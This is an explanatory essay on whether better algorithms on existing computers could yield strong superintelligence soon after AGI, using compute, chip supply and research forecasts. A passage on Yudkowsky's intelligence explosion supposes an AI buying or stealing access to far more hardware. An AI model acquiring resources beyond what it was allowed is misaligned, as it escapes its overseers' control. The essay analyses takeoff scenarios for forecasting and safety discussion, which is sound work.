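# Could better algorithms alone produce strong superintelligence soon after AGI, on the computers that already exist?

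## The claim and the terms it is made in

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build it within the next decade. People who agree about AGI often disagree about what would come afterwards. Some expect AIs far beyond human ability within months, because AIs would take over the work of improving AI. Others expect a longer wait, partly because of computer hardware.

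They claim that if AGI arrives within a few years, it will have to run for its first months on roughly the computers that existed when it arrived. They also claim that better algorithms on those computers could not produce strong superintelligence quickly, so it would come months, years or longer after AGI.

The opposite view is that AI progress could speed up and keep speeding up, with no growth in hardware, because AIs improve AI software. This is called a software intelligence explosion, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that one is plausible.

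### AGI and strong superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the bar for AGI at the ability of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An AI would meet it if it could, for example, learn an unfamiliar accounting program, plan a conference and draft a letter of complaint about as well as an ordinary office worker. Current models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many things from the start and only adequate at the tasks that had delayed its arrival.

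Strong superintelligence is an AI that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at nearly everything. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but does not qualify, because it can only play Go. An AI that did physics better than any living physicist would not qualify either if a large laboratory of physicists could still beat it. A strong superintelligence would have to find drugs better than the whole research staff of a drug company, practise law better than a large law firm, and do the same in virtually every other field. Genewein and colleagues have in mind groups of tens of thousands of people. They also allow the superintelligence to be a collective of millions of copies working in parallel.

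Other writers define superintelligence differently. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best individual human brains in practically every field. A less demanding definition would be met sooner after AGI, so two people can disagree about the length of the delay merely because they are using different definitions.

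### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

"Compute" means the hardware time that a piece of work uses, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Comparisons are usually made in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats AI companies' three uses of compute as separate inputs to progress. Training compute is used to build a model, which takes thousands of chips weeks or months of adjusting its internal numbers. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. A researcher who suspects a new training method works better might train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare them. Inference compute is used to run finished models, whether one copy is answering a customer or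 ten thousand copies are doing research. Much of the hardware can do any of these jobs, so a company that runs more copies to do research has fewer chips left for their experiments.

How much a company gets out of its chips depends on its algorithms. Here, algorithms include the design of the neural network, the training method, the choice of data, and the scaffolding, meaning the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through long tasks. Algorithmic progress is improvement in any of these. According to Cunningham and colleagues, by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. This factor is a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less training compute a new algorithm needs to match an old one's result. A gain of 700 over seven years is roughly 2.5 times a year, compounded.

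Such a number leaves out some improvements. For example, training on human feedback turned programs that only continued a text into assistants, which Forethought counts mainly as a new capability rather than a saving. The number also depends on the size of the training run. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements in language-model training were scale-dependent, meaning that they helped more in larger runs. Such an algorithm might save almost no compute on a small model and 90% on a very large one.

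Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In an example from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A company with the same chips in both years would then have ten times as much effective compute in 2025.

Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast effective compute grows by multiplying three yearly rates. A dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year.

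If hardware stays fixed, only the algorithmic improvement of 3 times a year remains, and a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. At 6 times a year, a higher estimate that Genewein and colleagues also cite, it takes about fifteen months. These rates may not hold in the months after AGI. Algorithms improved this fast while hardware was growing, which may have helped. But humans did most of the work, and a large workforce of AIs might go faster.

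### Why an early AGI matters

Forecasters with "short timelines" expect AGI within a few years. The sooner AGI arrives, the less hardware will be available to it. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If that growth continued, an AGI that arrived in 2032 would have about 250 times as much compute available for its largest training run as one that arrived in 2028.

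At the same growth rate, fourfold a year, three months add only about 40%, a small fraction of an order of magnitude. A company can't easily speed this up by spending more. Bostrom noticed this in the 1990s, when the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations a second and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million. He concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a modest increase in computing power in the short term.

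Short timelines give both sides some support, though. If AGI arrived early, on less hardware than people had thought necessary, that would be some evidence that intelligence takes little compute to run, and perhaps that superintelligence does too. The hardware would also keep growing. At fourfold growth a year, it would increase by a factor of 16 in two years, so "existing hardware" is a fair description of the first months after AGI but a poor one of the third year.

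### Three arguments for a delay

People who predict a delay often run together three arguments that need different evidence:

- (a) The existing hardware could not run a strong superintelligence, however good the algorithms.
- (b) It could run one, but nobody, human or AI, could find the algorithms quickly without more compute.
- (c) Researchers could find the algorithms quickly, but turning them into trained models would take too long.

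If argument (a) holds, strong superintelligence is impossible on existing computers, however good the algorithms, and the world has to wait for more chips, which will probably take years.

Argument (b) is about research. AI researchers learn a great deal from experiments, and experiments use compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a version of this argument from the research institute Epoch AI, which says that if experiments and insight cannot easily replace each other, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Good ideas might also become harder to find, which would slow even a huge AI workforce.

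Argument (c) is that training takes time. A better algorithm produces a better model only after a training run, which can take months. Taken alone, this argument tends to give a shorter delay than (a) does, since a company can finish several training runs in the time it takes to build up a much larger stock of chips.

A fast transition requires all three of these arguments to be wrong. Someone who gave each argument a one-in-three chance of being right, and treated them as independent, would have to put the chance of a fast transition at about 30%.

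But they are connected, so that sum is too pessimistic about speed. Forethought examines the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, the shortage of compute for experiments and the length of training runs, and finds that more efficient algorithms might get around both by reducing the compute each experiment needs and shortening training runs. If efficiency rose fast enough, (b) and (c) could fail together.

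One can also reject one argument and hold another. The LessWrong post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* rejects (a), arguing that current compute already seems sufficient for superintelligence given the right algorithms. Yet it describes early AGIs that think fast and learn slowly, because they pick up deep new skills only when someone trains the next model, which takes weeks to months. These AGIs would have no great advantage over humans in inventing something better, and takeoff might not come until the 2040s. The post offers this date as an upper bound, not a prediction, and gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032.

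### Where the question came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought the machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once (quoted in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good). He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century.

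The weak point of the claim is the word "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine that can improve its successor does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or some other input may run short.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He and Robin Hanson had argued over this question some years earlier in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky borrowed a number, k, from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new fissions that one fission sets off. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

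With k below one, self-improvement peters out, since each gain takes exponentially more computing than the last. With k slightly above one, progress resembles ordinary economic growth, and AIs speed it up gradually. With k well above one, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky defended this last possibility partly by pointing to human evolution, which did not need longer and longer to produce each new gain in brainpower. That is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but we can learn very little from it about how much progress a given stock of chips will allow.

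In his intelligence explosion, the AI would rewrite its own software, or buy or steal access to orders of magnitude more hardware, so it would not need new chip factories. The second route assumes that the AI starts out running on a small fraction of the world's existing computing power.

Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) described a scenario in which radical superintelligence arrives within "weeks, hours". His 2014 book of the same name was more careful. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, the book distinguished a fast takeoff of minutes to days from a moderate one of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries. Bostrom modelled the speed of takeoff as the effort put into improving the system divided by its "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making it smarter. He expected effort to rise once the AI began contributing and thought recalcitrance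 might well fall, so he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely.

Some of his reasons for low recalcitrance now look weaker. He suggested that a new human-level AI might gain a great deal by reading the whole internet or by moving to more hardware. A participant in the reading group objected that developers would surely have used up such easy gains before reaching human level. The objection has proved right about reading, since language models were trained on much of the internet long before anyone called them AGI.

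The post *Foom & Doom 1* describes the older picture as a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with very little compute reaches superintelligence within days or weeks. Modern AI instead improved as companies used much more compute, and forecasters began to build their models around compute. In Davidson's report, developers reach AGI by scaling up and improving existing methods, and the remaining gap is measured in effective compute. His best guess, in the summary *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, was that AGI requires 10,000 times more effective compute than an AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value.

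The hardware argument is strong mostly because of this change. An AGI that needs one of the largest clusters on Earth from the start has much less room to expand into the world's data centres than one that starts on a computer in a basement.

### When the clock starts

Forecasts of the delay start from different points. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* measures it from AGI. Forethought measures it from full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, measure it from a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches a company's best engineer at any coding task while being much faster and cheaper.

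These milestones could be years apart and could come in either order. The median human cannot do frontier AI research, so AGI in Genewein and colleagues' sense might arrive well before full automation. But AI companies train their models heavily on programming and research, and could automate their own staff's work while the models still fail at things most people find easy. Suppose superintelligence comes one year after full automation. It would then come two years after AGI if AGI arrived a year before full automation, but only six months after AGI if AGI arrived six months after full automation.

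## The hardware available in the first months after AGI

AI companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on the H100 chip that Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, introduced in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. A chip with twice that peak counts as two H100e.

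By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million.

The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and has grown a little more slowly since. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, from November 2026, puts the latest yearly growth in compute at 2.6 times. If the stock grows 2.6 to 3 times over 2026, chipmakers will have sold 52 to 60 million H100e by the end of December, and 42 to 48 million will be running. Even AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario in which AI advances very quickly, assumed growth of only 2.25 times a year, which would give about 41 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later.

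### Who has the chips and what they do with them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what the leading developers were using, whoever owned it:

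| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Together, these total about 6 million chips, under 40% of those then running. The rest did other work, such as selecting posts and advertisements to show on Instagram or running models from smaller developers.

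The leading companies' computing power has grown a lot since. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI give OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres each by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 and about 1.4 respectively. Newer chips also do more work per watt. Another quadrupling would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025.

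Epoch AI infers from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Other developers show the same pattern.

The size of the largest training runs makes this easier to believe. Our World in Data, a statistics website that charts Epoch AI's figures, gives the highest estimate to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A million H100e working at 40% of their peak speed would get through that in two weeks. If OpenAI's fleet averaged four million H100e over 2026, the run used about 1% of the year's compute. (The true record may be higher, since many of the newest leading models have no estimate.)

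A much larger run is therefore possible without any new chips. SpaceX planned this year to expand Colossus 2, its data centre in Tennessee, to around 1.4 million H100e. At the same 40%, a site of that size could do about nine times GPT-6 Astra's training in three months. Anyone who argues that the first AGI will be limited to existing hardware has to account for this spare capacity, at least if AGI arrives soon and comes from a run of ordinary size.

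### Why the stock can hardly jump

Suppose a company decides, in the week after AGI arrives, that it wants ten times as many chips.

The first chips added after AGI would be ones that manufacturers have already finished. They still have to go into servers, and the servers into data centres, which Epoch AI assumes takes between six weeks and six months. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year.

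A newly ordered chip takes longer. The factory spends roughly three months turning a blank silicon wafer into processors, which the manufacturer then packages with stacks of fast memory. With testing, assembly and installation, a chip would take around half a year to start running even if its order didn't have to wait behind others, as orders now do. Packaging and fast memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Ordinary memory is scarce too. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He doesn't expect much relief before 2028, when many new factories should open.

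Those factories take the longest to expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A new factory takes two years or more to build and equip. It also needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the wafer. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes these machines. It delivers several dozen a year, and buyers generally order more than a year ahead.

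The chips then need buildings and electricity. Developers now take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is very fast for construction on this scale, but far too slow to matter in the first months. Sites are often delayed by the wait for power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents a financial model of data centres in which the date when power arrives matters more than its price. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site over $500 million during its life, so its owner should be willing to pay double the usual price for electricity to open a year sooner. Even so, companies evidently can't avoid the wait by paying more. The International Energy Agency reported in November 2026 that the production and distribution of power were barely keeping up with AI data centres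 (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*).

AGI might shorten some of these waits, for example by planning construction better or getting more usable chips from each wafer. But most of the chips that come into use in the first three months after AGI will have left the factory before it arrived, and the data centres they go into will have been under construction for a year or more.

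### What ordinary growth adds

The stock of hardware still grows during these months, because companies placed their orders long before. The first three rows below use the yearly hardware growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, compounded over shorter periods. The fourth uses the latest worldwide growth rate, and the last uses OpenAI's rate in 2024 and 2025.

| Source of growth | Rate per year | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
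|---|---|---|---|---|
| More spending | 2.5× | +26% | +58% | +150% |
| Better chips | 1.5× | +11% | +22% | +50% |
| Both | 3.75× | +39% | +94% | +275% |
| World stock, latest year | 2.6× | +27% | +61% | +160% |
| OpenAI, 2024–2025 | 4× | +41% | +100% | +300% |

Available computing power grows by between a tenth and a seventh of an order of magnitude in three months. In a year it grows by about half an order of magnitude, which is no longer negligible.

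The combined rate of 3.75 may be too high for the next few years because it is based on averages over a decade. The largest cloud companies have recently raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these imply growth of about 2.2 times a year, which Epoch AI loosely describes as two to three times.

Raw operations are also an imperfect measure of how many AIs the chips can run. An AI working through a long task has to keep fetching text it has already processed, so a chip's memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. Memory has been improving faster than arithmetic. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the same year that compute grew by a factor of 2.6. At that rate, capacity would grow 46% in three months.

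### What a company could do at once

A company that had just built an AGI would have quicker ways to get more research compute than ordering chips, such as reassigning the chips that serve its customers. If it divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2025, using every chip for research would quickly double its research compute. But it would lose nearly all its revenue at a time when it might badly want money for hardware. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and a developer may have no power to reassign those chips.

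It could also rent computing power from a rival. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025. So a company can add a lot of computing power within months if a rival is willing to supply it. Such deals will probably get harder to find. By May the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% in the year, as Epoch AI noted, and long contracts cover much of the supply.

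Google is unusual in owning its chips. It had about 4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million. Google could have given DeepMind two and a half times that number by breaking its cloud contracts and switching off the systems that choose advertisements.

OpenAI has 7 million of the roughly 45 million H100e running worldwide, so renting every other AI chip would give it less than seven times its present compute. More realistically, it might at most double its fleet by renting and double the share used for research by dropping customers. That would give researchers four times as much compute, a little over half an order of magnitude, and the company could only do it once.

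### Will the build-out slow down?

How fast the stock of hardware grows around the time of AGI depends on when AGI comes. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* forecasts that growth will slow after about 2028, because shortages of EUV machines and skilled workers will keep industry from raising yearly production at the recent pace. It forecasts a second slowdown from about 2032, as chips wear out or become obsolete. If factories make 100 chips a year and each chip lasts five years, the stock stops growing at 500, because every new chip then replaces an old one. Further growth would require higher production, perhaps from factories built by robots.

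One of the readers who objected to the post pointed to Nvidia's plans for a new chip design in 2028, better packaging and faster memory. The reader also argued that TSMC, having built too few clean rooms for 2026 and 2027, was unlikely to repeat the mistake. The author replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that newer manufacturing processes need more passes through an EUV machine for each wafer, so total output will depend on the number of EUV machines. This is a good answer for the chips' total arithmetic capacity, but a weaker one for running AIs, where faster memory has recently brought large gains.

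The same reader thought that other suppliers would fill any gap Nvidia left, and they have grown. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. But TSMC makes those chips with the same EUV machines it uses for Nvidia's, so this growth does little to relieve a shortage of machines.

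China could in principle add a separate supply, but it is still small. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 against Nvidia's 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million at the end of that year, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to a New York Times report quoted in the newsletter post *Weekly*. Their stock grew nearly fivefold in two years, but the world's grew faster. Export controls also keep EUV machines out of China. Chinese factories may get around this by 2030, but shipments so far don't suggest that they already have.

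Epoch AI expects a slowdown for a different, financial reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, which they can do only while other companies still have chips for them to take over. If the two had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry. To sustain fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Even constant spending would enlarge the stock of chips for years, so Epoch AI expects growth to slow rather than stop.

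The sales figures don't settle the matter yet. The compute that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, which could be chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The argument from money seems stronger, since it doesn't depend on a guess about lithography. If this argument is right, the stock of compute will still be growing quickly if AGI arrives in 2027, but will be far larger and growing slowly if it arrives in 2033.

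### How many copies of an AGI could one company run?

Suppose AGI arrived this month, December 2026, at a company with as much compute as OpenAI. We can estimate how many copies of the AGI the company could run from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Epoch AI calculated roughly how many tokens (words or pieces of words) 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The calculation was adjusted to match 111 measured runs of a closely related model.

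How fast the chips could generate text depends heavily on how much text each request contains. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, this falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000, to 500 million. Research involves long documents and a lot of code, so the last figure is probably the closest for that work.

The assumptions for the example are these:

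- The company has 7 million H100e, four times OpenAI's estimated fleet a year earlier.
- Half of them, 3.5 million, run copies of the AGI, and the company serves no customers. The other half go on with experiments and training.
- Each H100e writes as many tokens as in Epoch AI's estimate, where the Blackwell chips amount to about 8 million H100e.
- Each copy writes 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's estimate.
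- The AGI needs ten times as much hardware per token as Kimi K2.6.

The company's 3.5 million H100e are 44% of 8 million, so they could generate about 220 million tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, or 22 million running the AGI. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for roughly 600,000 copies of the AGI.

The last assumption is the most uncertain, because nobody knows how large the first AGI will be. The table shows the results if the AGI needs as much compute to run as Kimi K2.6, or a hundred times as much.

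| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Same cost as Kimi K2.6 | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 250 million | 25 million | 2.5 million |
| 25,000 | 75 million | 7.5 million | 750,000 |
| 128,000 | 6 million | 600,000 | 60,000 |

Thirty-five tokens a second is about 26 words a second, or ten times as fast as most people talk. It is much less clear that an AGI would work ten times as fast as a person, because it might need more words to reach the same conclusion and would have to wait for its experiments, as people do. But it could work all 168 hours of the week, compared with about 40 for a person.

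The company could also run fewer copies, each at a higher speed. To generate each token, a rack of 72 chips has to read the model's parameters from memory (500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6), and one read can serve hundreds of copies. With fewer copies on a rack, each copy gets its tokens sooner, but the rack generates fewer tokens in total. The estimate of 600,000 copies may be too low for long tasks, though, because a copy that keeps the results of its earlier processing in memory between requests doesn't have to process all 128,000 tokens again each time.

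Even the lowest figure in the table, 60,000 copies, is many times larger than the research staff of any AI company. But the experiments would still have to run on the other half of the chips. Those 3.5 million H100e would give each copy about six if 600,000 copies shared them equally.

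## Whether the existing hardware could run a superintelligence in principle

A company with 600,000 copies of an AGI would have an enormous workforce, but not necessarily a strong superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define the standard by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology and knowledge of 2010. A strong superintelligence must reliably beat their result on virtually any problem, in a tenth of the time or less. The comparison uses 2010 because experts with newer technology might spend the ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

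### More copies, faster copies or better minds

Better algorithms could help meet this standard by letting the same chips run more copies of an AI, or by making each copy think faster or better.

More copies help most when the work divides into independent parts, as when a drug company screens thousands of molecules. Speed helps when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. Better minds matter when a problem needs an idea that ordinary people wouldn't have however long they tried. No human organisation can copy its experts, but a company can duplicate an AI together with its memories, as Genewein and colleagues point out. If one copy spends a month learning a field, the company can have a thousand specialists the next day.

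The first AGI might already do well on number of copies and speed. Over ten years, 30,000 experts put in 300,000 person-years of work. In one year, 600,000 copies working day and night at human speed would put in about 2.5 million, and even 60,000 copies, the lowest estimate in the example above, would put in 250,000. The copies would also have to complete ten years of successive steps in one year. Working day and night gives them a factor of about four, so each copy would have to think roughly two and a half times as fast as a person. That seems plausible for an AI that writes ten times as fast as people talk.

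Quality is the harder part. An AGI need only match the median human, and no number of ordinary office workers could have designed the chips it runs on. Copies of such an AGI would probably beat experts at some problems by sheer effort and fail completely at others. So argument (a), that existing hardware could not run a strong superintelligence, is mostly a claim about how good a mind a given number of chips can run.

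### What a million-fold gain would buy

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how gains in effective compute change the number of AI copies a company can run, their speed and their ability. He starts from the point where AI research is fully automated. He guesses that a company could then run 20,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. For every tenfold gain from better algorithms, he expects three times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able.

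The standard deviations refer to the spread of ability within a profession. Someone one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone two above is better than 98%. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median.

The last column below gives Greenblatt's own rounded figures for a million-fold gain. The middle column applies the same rates to a thousand-fold gain.

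| | At full automation | After a thousand-fold gain | After a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 540,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50× | 100× | 200× |
| Ability compared with the best human | slightly lower | about 3 standard deviations higher | about 6 standard deviations higher |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses this conversion with a slightly different starting point. In its example, a million-fold gain turns 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed into 30 million at 120 times human speed. The gap in ability between the new AIs and the top human expert is about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. Greenblatt's figures for a profession of two million give a ratio of only 1.2. The ratio is about two if the "median" is the median employee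 of an AI company, who is much better than the median of the profession. Two people using the same conversion can therefore mean AIs of quite different ability.

If the conversion is even roughly right, a million-fold gain far exceeds the standard. Twenty million copies running at 200 times human speed do as much work as four billion people, and each copy is better than any human. A thousand-fold gain would probably be enough, since it gives the equivalent of 54 million workers, all much better than the best human.

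But these gains start from AIs that are already nearly as good as the best researchers. An AGI that was average in every profession would first have to improve by about 4.5 standard deviations, which would take nearly four more tenfold gains at Greenblatt's rate, or about seven in all. The total is probably lower in fields such as programming, where the first AGI is likely to be much better than average.

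The conversion is weakly supported, and Greenblatt describes it as more speculative than most of his work. The figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes largely from exams. OpenAI's GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, and it scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, a test for American college applicants, 1.2 higher on the law school admission test and 1.4 higher on a verbal test for graduate school applicants. OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each gained about one standard deviation over the previous one in programming and mathematics contests. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests a higher figure, 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, and the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, suggests 2 to 4.

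Over six orders of magnitude, 0.5 standard deviations per tenfold gain adds up to 3, and 4 per tenfold gain adds up to 24. Nobody knows what 24 standard deviations would mean, because human ability probably tops out at seven to nine above the median. Greenblatt also warns that extra ability might stop being very useful slightly beyond the human range, even if it is very valuable within it.

Effective compute measures savings in training, but the existing chips must also run the better AIs. A thousand times as many copies, each four times as fast, can fit on the same chips only if the compute needed to run an AI at a given speed falls by a factor of 4,000. Forethought bases its estimate of this saving on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. It estimates that when training becomes four times as efficient, the compute needed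 to run a model of the same ability falls by a factor of two to four. A million-fold gain in training efficiency would then reduce the compute needed to run a model by a factor of between a thousand and a million. At the lower end, Greenblatt's extra copies would already need more than the whole saving, leaving no compute to make them smarter. Techniques that reduce only the compute needed to run a model, such as compressing it after training, might make up the difference.

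### How much better could algorithms get?

Forethought estimates that the limit on algorithmic efficiency is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. It gets this range by estimating how much less efficient that AI's training is than human learning, and then how much less efficient human learning is than the best possible learning.

For the first part, Forethought takes a human lifetime of learning to be about 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that developers train the AI with 10²⁸ FLOP. If the AI also uses compute as efficiently as a human expert when it runs, its training is 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) less efficient than human learning. Forethought calls this a toy calculation and gives a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

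The 10²⁸ figure is a reasonable guess. It is about ten times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which puts it within reach of existing hardware. If AGI came from a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's instead, the gap would be three orders of magnitude.

The estimate of the brain's computation matters more. Learning for thirty years, or about a billion seconds, with 10²⁴ FLOP means 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. One H100 peaks at about twice that. If 10¹⁵ is right, a company with 7 million H100e has enough computing power for several million human minds, and the brain shows that some algorithm can produce a human mind with that much computation. But some people think that copying the brain's computation would take more than 10²² FLOP a second. In that case, all the AI chips now running in the world, at peak speed, could imitate at most nine people. Today's AIs would also already need far less computation to learn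 than humans do, which would support argument (a).

There are good reasons to prefer the lower figure. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that most of the brain's computation is probably visible in the signals that pass between synapses, the connections between neurons. These signals are far too few to need 10²² FLOP a second. The very high figures come from calculating the most computation that physics would allow with the brain's energy supply. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, the physicist David Wolpert expects this method to overestimate substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

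For the second part, Forethought lists ways in which an AI could learn better than a person does:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more experience than a human lifetime allows | 10–100,000× |
| Learning only what is relevant to the job | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3–100× |
| Combining the advantages of the most able humans | 3–10× |
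| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Direct communication between copies | 3–10× |

The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Forethought thinks 14 is extreme and that some rows may include the same gain, so it lowers the high estimate to 10. Adding the earlier gap of 2 to 6 gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are mostly guesses. Six of the seven rows have the same lower figure, 3, which could as easily have been 1.5. Some rows rest on real differences between brains and computers, but the size of the advantage is still unknown. For instance, a synapse can only respond to what happens near it, while a training algorithm can adjust every part of a network at once.

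The calculation behind the first row starts from the Chinchilla rule, which suggests training a language model on about 20 tokens for every parameter. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which Forethought treats as parameters, and takes in perhaps one "token" a second, or 10⁹ in thirty years. By the Chinchilla rule, the brain should have had two million times as much experience. A smaller network with more experience could match the brain with about 30,000 times less training compute.

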